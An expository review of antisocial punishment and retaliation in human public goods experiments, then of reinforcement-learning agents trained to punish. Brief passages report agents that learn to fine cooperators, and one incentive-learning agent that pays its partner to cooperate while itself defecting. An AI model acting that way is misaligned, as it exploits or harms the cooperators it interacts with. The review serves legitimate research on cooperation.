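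People may also punish cooperators because generosity makes others look bad. Pleasant and Barclay, in *Why hate the good guy?* (2018), told some participants that after the public goods game others would choose partners for a trust game, in which a player hands over money and hopes the partner will return some of it. Anyone hoping to be chosen could contribute more or try to make a rival contribute less. Participants who faced this competition imposed more antisocial punishment than those who did not. Differences in contributions, confusion about the rules and ordinary punishment of free riders did not explain the increase. The researchers also checked for retaliation, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *“You’re Making Us Look Bad!”*. The University of Guelph's *People Love to Hate on Do-Gooders, Especially at Work* (2018) adds that people fined cooperators even when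 this reduced the benefit to the whole group.

This is the most direct evidence for any of the motives, because the experimenters created the competition instead of inferring it from a correlation. Competition for partners cannot explain all antisocial punishment, however, because players in the 16 cities were anonymous and had no later partners to impress.

Spite could motivate players to punish cooperators even in anonymous games. With the one-to-three fine, a punisher who spends 1 token to fine the target 3 gains 2 on the target, although in a group of four the other two players each gain 1 on the punisher. If players punish to get ahead of the target, they should stop fining cooperators when the fee equals the fine. Sylwester and colleagues review conflicting tests of this prediction. In a Swiss experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, antisocial punishment disappeared when the fee equaled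 the fine. In Egas and Riedl's experiment with Dutch speakers, it made up 28 percent of punishments with the one-to-three fine and about 20 percent when fee and fine were equal. It still made up 13 percent when the fee was three times the fine, and a wish to get ahead cannot explain those punishments because they left the punisher further behind the target.

People destroy one another's money in other settings too. Karakostas et al., in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, pool 95 studies in which players could reduce others' income with no prospect of financial gain, and find large differences between studies.

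Dislike of deviation would explain why many people fine both low and high contributors. In the 16-city data, Eriksson and colleagues found that players used 46 percent of their chances to fine someone below the group's median contribution, 18 percent of those to fine someone above it and 8 percent of those to fine someone exactly at it. Confusion is an unlikely explanation, since confused players would have fined people at the median as often as anyone else. In Haifa, fines grew with the gap between the two players' contributions, as the theory predicts. But Herrmann and colleagues report that in most of their cities the highest contributors received less antisocial punishment than more moderate ones, which fits better with an attempt to push moderate contributors upward.

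Suleiman and Samid mention dislike of inequality as an alternative explanation, but it fits poorly when a low contributor fines someone who contributed more, because the low contributor is already richer and the fine widens the gap.

### What a payoff maximiser would do

A player who wants only tokens has no reason to fine a full contributor in an ordinary public goods game. The punisher loses the fee, plus another 0.4 tokens for every token the target withholds in response. Such a player might fine a moderate contributor in a fixed group, even while free riding, because the player gains 0.4 tokens for each extra token the target then contributes.

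Competition can give even an agent without emotions a reason to punish cooperators. If being chosen as a partner is worth more than the fee and the lost contributions, an agent gains by suppressing a generous rival. It can also gain if a prize goes to whoever finishes ahead of a particular opponent, so an artificial agent rewarded for its rank could learn to fine cooperators even though one rewarded for its own tokens would not. Revenge can also benefit an agent by deterring later fines, but it deters little when nobody knows who fined whom.

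Punishing out of dislike for deviation, by contrast, brings the punisher no direct benefit. It requires a preference for conformity, or a habit learned where conformity was rewarded. Punishing out of spite likewise requires a player who values another's loss for its own sake.

### Models in which anyone can punish

Evolutionary models can test whether antisocial punishment could spread simply because it raises the punisher's payoff. Most earlier models ruled it out by assumption, allowing only cooperators to punish and only free riders to be fined. Rand and Nowak removed that restriction. In their simulations, players meet in random groups of five. Each contributes, free-rides or stays out of the game as a "loner", who receives a fixed payoff lower than that from full cooperation but higher than that from universal free riding. Each strategy also specifies whether to fine each of these three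 types, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 strategies. Players tend to copy whoever earns most and occasionally try a new strategy.

Rand and Nowak calculated the long-run share of cooperators under 100,000 combinations of payoffs. The averages were as follows.

| Who may punish | Share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 34% |
| Cooperators, who may fine only free riders | 87% |
| Anyone, who may fine anyone | 34% |

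Without punishment, the population cycles: free riders displace contributors, loners displace free riders, and contributors displace loners. If only contributors can punish, the cycle usually stops at cooperation, because they heavily punish free riders who try to get in. When everyone can punish, loners can keep contributors out by punishing them, and free riders can do the same to loners. Punishment then protects whichever behaviour is already common, so it no longer favours contributors.

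The model shows that antisocial punishment can spread without anger or pride, but it does not closely match the experiments. In the model, loners, who stay out of the game, impose most of the fines on cooperators, whereas players in the 16 cities could not stay out. To look for a link between opting out and punishing cooperators, Rand and Nowak offered 196 online participants 50 cents to skip a public goods game. Those who took the money later spent more on fining full contributors in a game they could not skip. When the researchers removed loners from the model, free riders who punished cooperators always became the most common type, so that version cannot explain the high cooperation in Boston.

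*Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2017) describes a way for cooperation to survive in a model without loners. Players occupy fixed positions on a grid, interact only with their neighbours and copy neighbours who do well. Some contributors punish free riders, some free riders punish contributors, and the rest of both groups never punish.

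When the grid held only punishing contributors and antisocial punishers and the pot was multiplied by 3, the contributors died out whatever the fee and fine. Adding free riders who never punish could reverse this result. Next to contributors, these free riders avoid the fee that antisocial punishers pay, so they displace the antisocial punishers there. They form a thin layer around clusters of punishing contributors and shield them from attack. The contributors can defeat the free riders in this layer, and in one simulation they eventually took over the whole grid. Second-order free riding thus weakens antisocial punishment, just as it weakens the punishment of free riders.

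The rescue works only under certain conditions. If the fee is small compared with the fine, free riders who don't punish save too little to displace the antisocial punishers. If the fee is too large, contributors cannot sustain punishment either. Luck also matters, since on a grid of 640,000 players, punishing contributors nearly disappeared before one surviving cluster began to grow. When Szolnoki and Perc let everyone interact with everyone, the protective layer could not form, and cooperators died out unless the pot was multiplied by more than the number of players in a group. Above that threshold, contributing increases even a selfish player's own payoff.

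Later models have also produced mixed results. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) allowed every possible strategy and found that coordinated punishment of free riders can emerge, but that antisocial and opportunistic players make it unstable. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (Salahshour, 2021) found that punishment of free riders can evolve even without fixed neighbours if players contribute to a shared fund for it.

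## Retaliation and feuds

In most of the experiments described so far, players never learned who had fined them. Outside the laboratory, people often know who punished them, and some retaliate. Counter-punishment means punishing someone because they punished you. A feud is a chain of counter-punishments, each in response to the one before.

Retaliation can harm a group in two ways. Exchanging fines destroys tokens, and fear of retaliation can stop people from punishing free riders, which causes contributions to fall. This loss of deterrence is easy to miss because a group in which nobody dares to punish looks peaceful.

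### Letting the target answer

In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, Nikiforakis (2004) added a third stage to Fehr and Gächter's first experiment. After the fines, each player learned how many punishment points each of the others had assigned to them. Players could then pay to punish those who had punished them, but nobody else. The round ended there, so the original punishers could not retaliate in turn.

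Sixty students at Royal Holloway, University of London, played ten rounds without fines and ten in which they could fine one another and retaliate when fined. Another 24 played a control version without retaliation. Players' identification numbers changed every round, so no one could single out a particular person for revenge in a later round.

The table uses the 2004 draft's figures, with contributions out of 20 tokens.

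| | Groups reshuffled every round | Fixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Fines imposed | 136 | 91 |
| Fines that the target answered | 25% | 30% |
| Answers as strong as the fine | 55% | 44% |
| Answers stronger than the fine | 13% | 41% |
| Contribution without fines | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Contribution with fines and replies | 5.0 | 8.4 |
| Control: contribution without fines | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| Control: contribution with fines, no replies | 10.4 | 14.8 |

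(For the reshuffled groups with replies, the draft reports an average of 3.8 tokens, but its three equal-sized sessions averaged 6.8, 2.5 and 5.8, which works out at 5.0.)

Contributions in this experiment declined over the ten rounds, dropping from about 12 tokens to about 3.5 in the fixed groups, whereas in Zurich they rose or held steady once fines were available. Players also punished less than the Zurich students, even though they had more free riding to punish. They imposed about 0.38 fines per player per round, while the Zurich rate settled at about 0.6 even after most people were contributing.

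The fines also did less to raise contributions. About 30 percent of targets contributed more in the next round, compared with 78 to 89 percent in Zurich. Even targets who did not retaliate rarely increased their contributions. Nikiforakis suggests that they saw how reluctant the cooperators were to punish and expected cooperation to collapse anyway. One player in a fixed group spent most of his money on 77 punishment points without raising the group's contributions.

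Groups earned less with fines and retaliation than without any fines in nine of the ten rounds when membership was reshuffled, and in six of the ten when it was fixed. The published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), likewise concludes that when retaliation is possible, cooperators become less willing to punish free riders, cooperation breaks down, and groups earn less than groups without punishment.

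### A simple model of a feud

Suppose a first punishment destroys *H* tokens, counting both fee and fine. The target answers with probability *q*, and the answer is *k* times as strong, so it adds an expected *qk* × *H*. If the first punisher answers on the same terms, that adds (*qk*)² × *H*, and so on. The expected total is

total harm = *H* + *qk* × *H* + (*qk*)² × *H* + … = *H* ÷ (1 − *qk*)

The total expected harm from a feud is twice the original harm when *qk* is 0.5 and ten times the original harm when it is 0.9. If *qk* is 1 or more, each reply does at least as much expected damage as the one before, and the total grows without limit. In an actual game, the feud ends when a player runs out of tokens.

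The rates at Royal Holloway were far below that point. In the reshuffled groups *q* was 0.25, and most replies were about as strong as the fine, so *k* was probably close to 1. An unlimited chain would then raise the total harm by a third. In the fixed groups *q* was 0.3 and replies were often stronger. If they were one and a half times as strong as the fine on average, *qk* was 0.45 and an unlimited chain would raise the harm by about 80 percent. The harm would have grown without limit only if the average reply had been more than three times as strong as the fine.

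Even a modest risk of retaliation makes punishing much more expensive for the punisher. Under the one-to-three rule, a punisher pays 1 token and can expect to lose another 3 × *qk* tokens to retaliation. With *qk* at 0.25, punishing costs an expected 1.75 tokens instead of 1, an increase of three quarters, while the total harm rises by only a third. Nikiforakis also notes that everyone in the group benefits when a free rider reforms, but only the punisher suffers the retaliation. Members of larger groups should therefore be more tempted to leave the punishing to others.

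This price increase may make punishment fail. Hopfensitz and Reuben (2009), in *The Importance of Emotions for the Effectiveness of Social Punishment*, cite evidence that fines stop sustaining cooperation in public goods games when removing one token from a target costs more than half a token. Under the one-to-three rule, that cost starts at 0.33 tokens and rises to 0.58 when *qk* is 0.25.

A rough calculation suggests that in the fixed groups, replies to fines did more harm by weakening deterrence than by destroying tokens directly. Targets answered about 27 fines, and the 24 players made 240 decisions over ten rounds. If the average reply was 3 points, it took about 7.5 tokens from the punisher and cost the target a fee of 4 tokens, so replies destroyed about 1.3 tokens per player per round. Fines raised contributions by 4.8 tokens when targets could reply and by 8.4 when they could not,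 and the difference of 3.6 tokens would have been worth 2.2 tokens to each player. However, the size of the replies is an assumption, and the control had only three fixed groups.

### Separating revenge from enforcement

A second chance to punish could also help a group, because players could punish people who failed to fine free riders. *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment* (Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair, 2007) separated this use from revenge by changing what players learned between fining stages. The 120 participants in Rennes, France, played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, with six groups in each version. Players' labels again changed every round.

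| Version | Fining stages | What players learned about earlier fines | Average contribution | Points each player assigned in the first fining stage | Points assigned in all stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | – | 15.5 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Revenge only | 2 | Who fined them | 7.2 | 0.73 | 1.11 |
| No revenge | 2 | Who fined the others | 16.2 | 0.65 | 1.02 |
| Full information | 2 | Who fined whom | 10.6 | 0.46 | 1.03 |
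| Six-stage game | 5 | Who fined whom | 9.9 | 1.62 | 4.11 |

Allowing revenge lowered contributions by 8.3 tokens when players could not punish non-punishers (from baseline to revenge only) and by 5.6 tokens when they could (from no revenge to full information). Both drops were statistically significant. Letting players punish non-punishers raised contributions by 0.7 tokens without revenge and 3.4 tokens with it, but neither increase was significant. Players did use the second stage to punish non-punishers, but revenge had a larger effect on contributions.

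The revenge-only version gives clearer evidence of lost deterrence than the Royal Holloway data. Players in the revenge-only version assigned fewer points over two stages than the baseline players did in one, so extra fines cannot explain why they earned less. The 8.3-token drop in contributions explains it, because it lowered each player's earnings by 5.0 tokens a round. Average earnings were 19.94 tokens, about what players would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

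Denant-Boemont and colleagues also found that retaliation deterred punishers. In the revenge-only version, players who had punished more than average assigned about 0.48 fewer punishment points in the next round for each point they had received in retaliation. Players still wanted revenge when the punisher's identity was hidden. In the no-revenge version, fined players tended to target whoever had fined others heavily, apparently guessing that the same person had fined them.

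### When the exchange can continue

In the six-stage game, players could respond to retaliation with further punishment. Denant-Boemont and colleagues describe a round in which players A, B, C and D contributed 12, 8, 12 and 0 tokens. A assigned 5 punishment points to D, and D assigned 1 back. A then assigned 3 more, D assigned 2 back, and A assigned a final 2. In a later round, a player who had contributed 15 tokens and one who had contributed 5 exchanged points in every stage.

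Here the fines reduced earnings more than the loss of deterrence did. Contributions were 5.6 tokens below the baseline, which cost each player 3.3 tokens a round. Each player also received 2.6 more punishment points than in the baseline, and at about 2.6 tokens a point, those fines took roughly 7 tokens from each player, before counting fees. Average earnings were negative in the early rounds and stayed below 20 throughout.

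The feud model does not fit this game well. If *qk* were constant and below 1, fines would shrink from each stage to the next. Players assigned 1.62 points in the first fining stage and 0.53 in the second, but the number then rose slowly to 0.77 in the last. Some players seem to have saved their fines for the final stage, when nobody could retaliate.

An open-ended game removes that safe last move, because any fine leads to another stage. *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds* (Nikiforakis and Engelmann, 2011) used such a game, with few limits on who could punish whom. Players recognised the danger and chose strategies that kept feuds from starting. But this caution meant that they punished free riders much less when a feud could carry over from one round to the next, and cooperation and earnings fell increasingly behind those in groups where nobody could retaliate.

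That experiment lasted ten rounds. Engelmann and Nikiforakis later extended the open-ended game to 30 rounds in Melbourne, with fixed identification numbers. A player who could not afford to retaliate in one round could do so in a later one. These groups contributed nearly as much as groups with ordinary fines but did not earn significantly more than groups with no fines.

In the second half, players who could retaliate earned 24.3 tokens a round, 3.4 fewer than players with ordinary fines. Based on the reported figures, lower contributions account for 1.3 tokens of the gap. The other 2.0 tokens went on fees and fines, because players who could retaliate assigned 0.80 points per round, compared with 0.29 for players with ordinary fines. The difference in earnings was not statistically significant, partly because groups varied widely.

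Most of this heavy punishment came from two feuding groups. Across all 30 rounds, players assigned an average of 0.54 points in the first fining stage and 0.38 in later ones. If every later point had been a reply, *qk* would have averaged about 0.4, well below the level at which harm keeps growing. But this average combines groups that hardly retaliated with groups that kept feuding, and spending on fines peaked as late as rounds 20 to 23. Engelmann and Nikiforakis suggest that the longer game gave feuds more time to develop, and that the costs of feuds may explain why many groups leave punishment to a few members, such as the police or a head of department.

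### Why some groups avoid feuds

Open-ended punishment does not always end badly. Nicklisch and Wolff (2011), in *Cooperation Norms in Multiple-Stage Punishment*, ran an open-ended game with 144 people in Bonn, reshuffling the groups every round. Players first paid 1 token to announce that they would punish someone, then chose the size of the fine. In one version, the two uninvolved group members could say whether they approved.

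Contributions held steady at around half of players' tokens, and earnings rose to about 24.5, so cooperation need not collapse when players can retaliate. The experiment had no version without replies or without punishment, so it cannot show how much harm retaliation did.

Most exchanges were short. Between a quarter and a third of the announcements in the second fining stage were clear retaliation. In the third stage, only 8 percent of announcements responded to retaliation. Wolff (2009), in *Counterpunishment revisited*, adds that the longest round had eight fining stages and the next longest six, and that some of these stages consisted of follow-up fines by the same punisher.

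Nicklisch and Wolff offer an explanation for the difference from Royal Holloway. When the game allows exactly one reply, a free rider can retaliate safely. In an open-ended game, the punisher or anyone else can respond, which should make retaliation less attractive and leave people less afraid to punish. In the six-stage game, by contrast, everyone knew which stage was last, and early punishers may have imposed heavy fines to leave their targets too poor to retaliate.

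Retaliators faced little danger from other group members, since only about 7 percent of those who retaliated in the second stage were then fined by someone who had not been involved. Onlookers approved of 23 percent of the retaliation in the second stage and 50 percent in the third, but never of retaliation against a retaliation. When the original fine had been mild, they were less likely to approve if the retaliator had contributed little.

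The same data also offer evidence about antisocial punishment, the punishment of cooperators. In the version without approval votes, a group's lowest contributor almost never punished anyone in the first fining stage, but did so in about 4 to 5 percent of possible cases in the second. Nicklisch and Wolff infer that much of the fining of cooperators in single-stage games is revenge for earlier fines or a pre-emptive response to expected ones. With a second stage, people can wait to see whether they are fined before retaliating. The version with approval votes fits this explanation less well, because the lowest contributors there punished others in the first stage in 3 to 4 percent of possible cases.

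### Anger and guilt

Anger might explain why people retaliate when it gains them nothing. If so, discussing the decision with others might calm them. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, tested whether teams behave differently from individuals. Their 336 participants at the University of York played 15 rounds in groups of four players, where each player was either one person or a team of three. Teams chatted for a minute before each decision and followed the median of their members' choices. In the versions with punishment, players who were fined could fine their punishers back, under the one-to-three rule.

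Teams and individuals behaved much alike, and the option to punish did not significantly raise contributions or earnings for either. Most first-stage fines fell on people or teams who had contributed less than the group average, but targets retaliated whether or not they had deserved the fine. Individuals who fined low contributors lost an average of 1.9 tokens to retaliation, compared with 2.9 for those who fined high contributors. For teams, the averages were 1.7 and 1.3. Neither difference was significant at the 5 percent level.

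Two coders read the teams' chat logs and sorted the messages by motive. Teams retaliated more when a member suggested hitting back for an emotional reason, and no other reliably coded motive predicted retaliation. This evidence is limited, because a message counted in the emotional category only if it suggested retaliating. Kamei and Tabero did not run a version in which players could punish but not retaliate, so their experiment does not measure how much retaliation contributed to the disappointing result.

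Hopfensitz and Reuben measured players' emotions before each decision. In their two-player game, a first mover could give up 50 points, which the experimenters multiplied by six and passed to a second mover. The second mover then returned 150, 50 or 0 points. In one version, the first mover could then give up 1 point to take 4 from the second mover, who could punish back at the same rate. They took turns until one of them declined to punish or had no points left to lose. Everyone played twice, with a different partner each time.

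First movers punished 68 percent of returns below 150 points. Targets who could retaliate did so 40 percent of the time, and first movers who could retaliate in turn did so 56 percent of the time. All but one of these exchanges ended there because the first mover had no points left, so the low number of further replies does not mean that players were no longer angry.

Anger predicted whether first movers punished. Among targets, anger considered on its own did not predict retaliation, but guilt did. About 15 percent of targets who felt guilty retaliated, compared with 65 percent of those who did not. Every target who felt angry but not guilty retaliated, and none who felt both did. Guilty targets also tended to return more in their second game, but not to a statistically significant degree. These results suggest that guilt could restrain feuds, but they don't measure its effect well, because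 they all rest on about 20 cases and on participants' own reports of their feelings.

Punishment sustained cooperation here despite retaliation. About 87 percent of first movers cooperated in both punishment games, while without punishment the share fell from 85 to 46 percent. One reason may be that retaliation raised the cost of taking one point from a target only from 0.25 to 0.40 points, which is still below the half-token limit in public goods games. Another may be that only the first mover could punish a low return, so first movers could not leave punishment to others. However, average earnings were no higher than without punishment.

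### Retaliation in evolutionary models

Researchers use evolutionary models to study whether punishment can survive in a population where some people retaliate. Wolff's model contains free riders, contributors who never punish free riders, and contributors who do. Each type has two variants, one that retaliates when punished and one that does not. People sometimes copy whoever earns more and sometimes copy whatever is common. Punishers earn slightly less because they pay a fee to punish, so they survive only if people sometimes copy what is common.

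When nearly everyone already punishes, people need to copy the common behaviour only rarely for punishment to persist. With a contribution cost of 2, a fee of 1, a fine of 3 and mistakes in 1 percent of decisions, they need to copy it only about 0.3 percent of the time. If the game adds one stage for replies, Wolff's formulas give about 0.2 percent for punishers who do not hit back and 0.8 percent for punishers who do, so those who do not hit back are easier to sustain.

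Retaliation matters more when the population starts out mixed. If many people retaliate, fewer starting mixtures lead to cooperation, but if only a few do, Wolff finds that more mixtures lead to cooperation than when retaliation is impossible. The second result depends on the model's assumption that people weigh any difference in earnings against the largest difference the game allows. Feuds increase that largest difference, so the punishers' disadvantage looks smaller and conformity counts for more. This benefit might not appear if people compared earnings in another way.

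The model also assumes retaliation without explaining how it arose. Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite several other evolutionary models, including one by Janssen and Bushman, which suggest that, even in the long run, peer punishment is less likely to raise group earnings when players can retaliate.

### What remains without emotions

Some of the retaliation in these experiments cannot have been meant to deter future fines. At Royal Holloway, players in reshuffled groups retaliated against a quarter of the fines they received, although they were unlikely to gain from it later. In such groups, a reinforcement learner rewarded only for its own tokens should learn not to retaliate, just as it should learn not to punish free riders.

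Retaliation can be profitable when the same agents meet repeatedly. The Rennes figures allow a rough estimate of the gain. Retaliating with one point cost about 1 token and was associated with a drop of 0.48 points in what a heavy punisher assigned in the next round. Each point took about 2.4 tokens from its target. If the whole reduction benefited the player who had retaliated, it saved that player about 1.2 tokens, slightly more than the cost. If the reduction was spread evenly over the punisher's three possible targets, it saved the retaliator only 0.4 tokens, and the effect would have had to last about three rounds to cover the cost. Retaliation is therefore more profitable when agents can recognise one another from round to round, because a punisher can then learn to stop punishing a particular agent.

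Retaliation can end deterrence in a group of agents even if they feel no fear and never start a feud. An agent that punishes another and immediately receives a fine in return gets a lower reward, so training makes it less likely to punish again. Early in training, when agents act almost at random, even fines returned by accident could teach them to stop punishing before they learn that punishment can reform a free rider.

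Reinforcement learners also lack the guilt that seemed to keep people from retaliating in Hopfensitz and Reuben's experiment. Only the fee for retaliating and the risk of further retaliation would restrain them. Language-model agents may retaliate out of a habit learned from their training text. Researchers could distinguish strategy from habit by letting agents retaliate in the last stage of a round that they know is final. Retaliation at that point carries a fee and cannot deter anyone, so an agent that still retaliates is not doing so to protect its future earnings.

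## How reinforcement learners come to punish

A reinforcement learner rewarded only with its own payoff usually does not learn to punish, so researchers have had to give their agents a reason to do so. That reason largely determines which human failures, such as fining cooperators or starting feuds, the agents could show.

### Why punishing does not pay by default

A punisher gives up reward immediately for a later gain that it shares with others, and most training algorithms give less weight to later rewards. In the berry-gathering experiment described below, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 1 percent, so a point earned 100 steps later counts for 0.37 points and one earned 500 steps later counts for less than 0.01.

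A further obstacle is that the punished agent takes time to learn. Training consists of many episodes, each a complete run of the game. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, point out that ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with rewards from the same episode. But when one agent rewards another for behaving differently, the recipient's behaviour usually changes only after many policy updates, spread over many episodes. By then, the algorithm no longer connects the change with the reward that prompted it. The same reasoning applies to penalties.

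Yang and colleagues tested this in a game called Escape Room. In its simplest version, one of two agents must pull a lever, losing 1 point, before the other can leave through a door and collect 10. Ordinary learners never managed this. When the researchers added an action that gave points to the other agent, some runs succeeded and others failed.

One solution gives each agent a separate function that sets payments to the others. The agents play an episode, update their policies using the payments they received, and play again. Each agent then adjusts its payment function according to its own score in the second episode, minus what it paid out. Pairs of these agents came close to the highest possible combined score in the game Escape Room. However, the function can only pay other agents, not fine them. An agent may also use it selfishly. When one such agent played a repeated prisoner's dilemma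 against an ordinary learner, it paid its partner to cooperate while defecting itself, and the pair earned less than if both had cooperated.

Researchers who wanted agents to punish mostly took a simpler route and changed the reward so that punishing pays immediately.

### Agents that dislike inequality

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues gave agents an internal penalty for unequal earnings. Some agents lost reward when they earned less than the others, and some when they earned more.

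An agent whose internal reward falls when it is behind can gain immediately by fining an agent that is ahead. Suppose that, with two agents, each point by which the second is ahead reduces the first agent's internal reward by *w* points. If the first agent spends 1 point to fine the second 3 points, the gap narrows by 2. The fine therefore raises the first agent's total reward if 2*w* is greater than 1, even if the second agent never changes its behavior.

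Even a few agents that disliked being behind produced cooperation, because they punished defectors at the time of the offence. They were most useful where agents could overuse a shared resource. Agents that disliked being ahead cooperated without punishing anyone, but only when a group had enough of them. They worked best in public goods problems such as Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. In groups of five such agents, two cleaned consistently. When Hughes and colleagues delayed this internal reward, its benefit disappeared, which suggests that its timing was important.

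This method needs no rule about what counts as a violation, but the agents must be able to see what others earn. It also leads them to punish wealth instead of conduct. In a public goods game the free rider is usually the richest player, so punishing the richest player usually means punishing the free rider. But if an agent is ahead because it is more skilled or luckier, the same internal penalty would give others a reason to fine it.

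### A bounty for punishing violators

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) used a more direct method and rewarded agents for punishing anyone who broke a rule. They were studying how groups learn to enforce social norms, including norms that seem to have no purpose.

Eight agents, drawn from a population of 12, move around a small two-dimensional world collecting berries of 24 colours. Each berry is worth 4 points, and berries grow back quickly enough that the agents don't compete for them. One colour is poisonous, and 100 steps after eating a berry of that colour, an agent starts to earn only 1 point per berry. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps. The agents start training with no knowledge of berries, poison or punishment, and they see only nearby coloured pixels.

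Eating poison harms only the eater, so other agents gain nothing if the eater stops. Punishing the eater is therefore third-party punishment, meaning punishment by agents that the act did not harm.

The researchers trained separate populations under three conditions: no rules, a taboo on the poisonous berry, and a taboo on both the poisonous berry and one harmless berry. They called the ban on the harmless berry a "silly rule". When an agent eats a taboo berry, the program marks the agent by changing its colour in the other agents' view. The agent cannot see its own mark, which disappears once another agent has punished it.

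Agents punish by firing a beam at a nearby agent. The payoffs, in points, depend on whether the target has a mark.

| Target | Punisher | Target's loss | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |

The punisher always loses 20 points, but gains the 35 points taken from the target if the target is marked. The net gain of 15 points is almost as much as four healthy berries provide, so it is worth spending some time chasing a violator. The study's first version, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), used the same payoffs for punishing.

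A berry is worth 4 points and the fine is 35, so even without the poison, eating a taboo berry loses points on average if the chance of being punished is above about 11 percent. The fine also usually comes before the poison takes effect. By then the agent has eaten many other berries and is unlikely to connect the poison's damage to the right one. Agents trained without rules never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, while those trained under either set of rules did.

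After the initial learning, groups with rules also earned more than groups without them, even after subtracting the points lost to punishment. Each correct punishment takes 20 points from the group, and avoiding poison saves 3 points on every later berry. A punishment therefore produces a net gain if it prevents a poisoning that would have affected at least seven berries.

### Why a pointless taboo sped up learning

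The agents first learned to stop firing at unmarked agents, because those shots only reduced their reward. Next, they became better at finding and hitting marked agents, so the number of successful punishments rose steeply. They learned to avoid taboo berries last, and punishments then fell because there were fewer violators. An agent cannot learn from punishment to obey a taboo until other agents punish violations fairly reliably.

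The silly rule helped agents learn to punish. With two taboo berries, agents broke the rules more often early in training, so they got more practice at punishing one another. They had to learn to avoid each forbidden colour separately, but skill at punishing carried over between rules, because chasing and hitting a marked agent is the same task whichever berry it ate. Because agents punished better under the silly rule, they learned to avoid the poison sooner, and this benefit eventually outweighed the losses from punishing a harmless act.

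Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods and compared 15 populations that had both the useful rule and the silly rule with 15 that had only the useful one. Populations with both rules earned significantly more only in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, so the benefit was temporary. The differences in the fourth and fifth periods remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Later in training, agents with both rules ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one, even though two kinds of berry were taboo for them instead of one.

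To check what individual agents had learned, the researchers turned learning off and put a copy of each agent in a room with only a poisonous berry or a marked agent. Agents trained with the silly rule approached the berry less readily and punished the marked agent sooner. This supports the explanation that they had practised punishing, because nothing else in the room could have influenced them.

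Comparing populations within each condition gives weaker support. With only the useful rule, populations that punished more early on spent less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). With the silly rule, the correlation was −0.39, which could be due to chance.

In an earlier simulation by Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, silly rules had a different benefit. Group members could watch whether others enforced the silly rules to judge whether the group would enforce its important ones. In the berry world, the benefit came from practice at punishing, so a designer who could train agents to punish in some other way might not need a silly rule.

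### Learning from the group what to punish

In the berry world, the researchers chose which berries were taboo, and the program detected every violation. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the agents have neither kind of help and learn what to punish from what the group has punished before.

Each agent has a classifier, a neural network that estimates whether the group would punish what the agent sees another agent doing. The classifier learns from a public record of every occasion when one agent had another within range of its beam. The record includes what the first agent saw and whether it fired, and holding fire counts as approval.

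The classifier then affects the agent's reward as follows.

| Agent's choice | Classifier's estimate that the group would punish | Added reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fires | At least 50% | Bonus |
| Fires | Below 50% | Penalty, twice the size of the bonus |
| Holds fire | Any | None |

An agent earns a bonus for punishing whatever the group tends to punish. A first hit freezes the punished agent for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards deducts 10 points from its score and removes it from the game for another 25 steps.

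Vinitsky and colleagues tested the agents in two games where a group has to agree on what work to do and get enough members to do it. In one game, 16 agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and half from green. Every agent would rather eat than plant. The other game, a version of Cleanup, has two kinds of pollution, and apples grow only if the group concentrates on cleaning one of them. An agent's colour shows what work it last did, or that it has recently eaten instead of working.

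Groups with the classifier earned more in both games than groups of ordinary learners. Their agents hit one another about as often in the berry game and more often in the pollution game, so the improvement must have come from a change in whom they punished. In the berry game, agents who planted the dominant colour were less likely to be hit than those who free-rode or planted a rival colour.

The rule a group settles on depends partly on chance. Early in training, agents fire almost at random or to drive off competitors for food. The classifier and bonus then amplify whatever pattern appears. Some groups settled on planting blue berries, although every agent would have preferred red or green.

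The method also depended on stopping the classifier's training early. When Vinitsky and colleagues let it continue in the pollution game, group earnings rose sharply and then fell. They suggest two possible reasons. Agents quickly stopped free riding, so stray hits may increasingly have landed on cooperators, training the classifier to treat cooperation as something the group disapproves of. Or the classifier may have lost its ability to recognise free riding once it became rare. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations, but if the first is right, antisocial punishment can arise without envy or revenge.

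Agents that learned only from punishments they had witnessed did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as agents with access to the full public record.

### Letting the punisher keep the fine

*Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021) tries to solve second-order free riding by removing the fee for punishing and giving the fine to the punisher. In each round, the program pairs agents at random. Each agent decides whether to cooperate or defect and may also name one of these actions to penalise, without knowing which its partner will take. If the partner takes the named action, the fine moves from the partner to the agent. If not, the agent loses nothing.

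In tests using public goods games with 32, 64 and 128 agents, cooperation rose above 90 percent at every group size with penalties, but stayed low and unstable without them. The fines only moved points from one agent to another, so punishment did not reduce the total.

Yet some agents kept penalising cooperation. In games with 64 agents and a fine of 160 points, the population ended up divided roughly as follows.

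| Own action | Action penalised | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Defection | 50 |
| Cooperate | Cooperation | 10 |
| Defect | Cooperation | 4 |

These figures imply that most of the late fines fell on cooperators. The 14 agents that penalised cooperation nearly always met a cooperator, which gives about 13 successful fines a round. The 50 that penalised defection rarely met a defector, so they collected about three a round.

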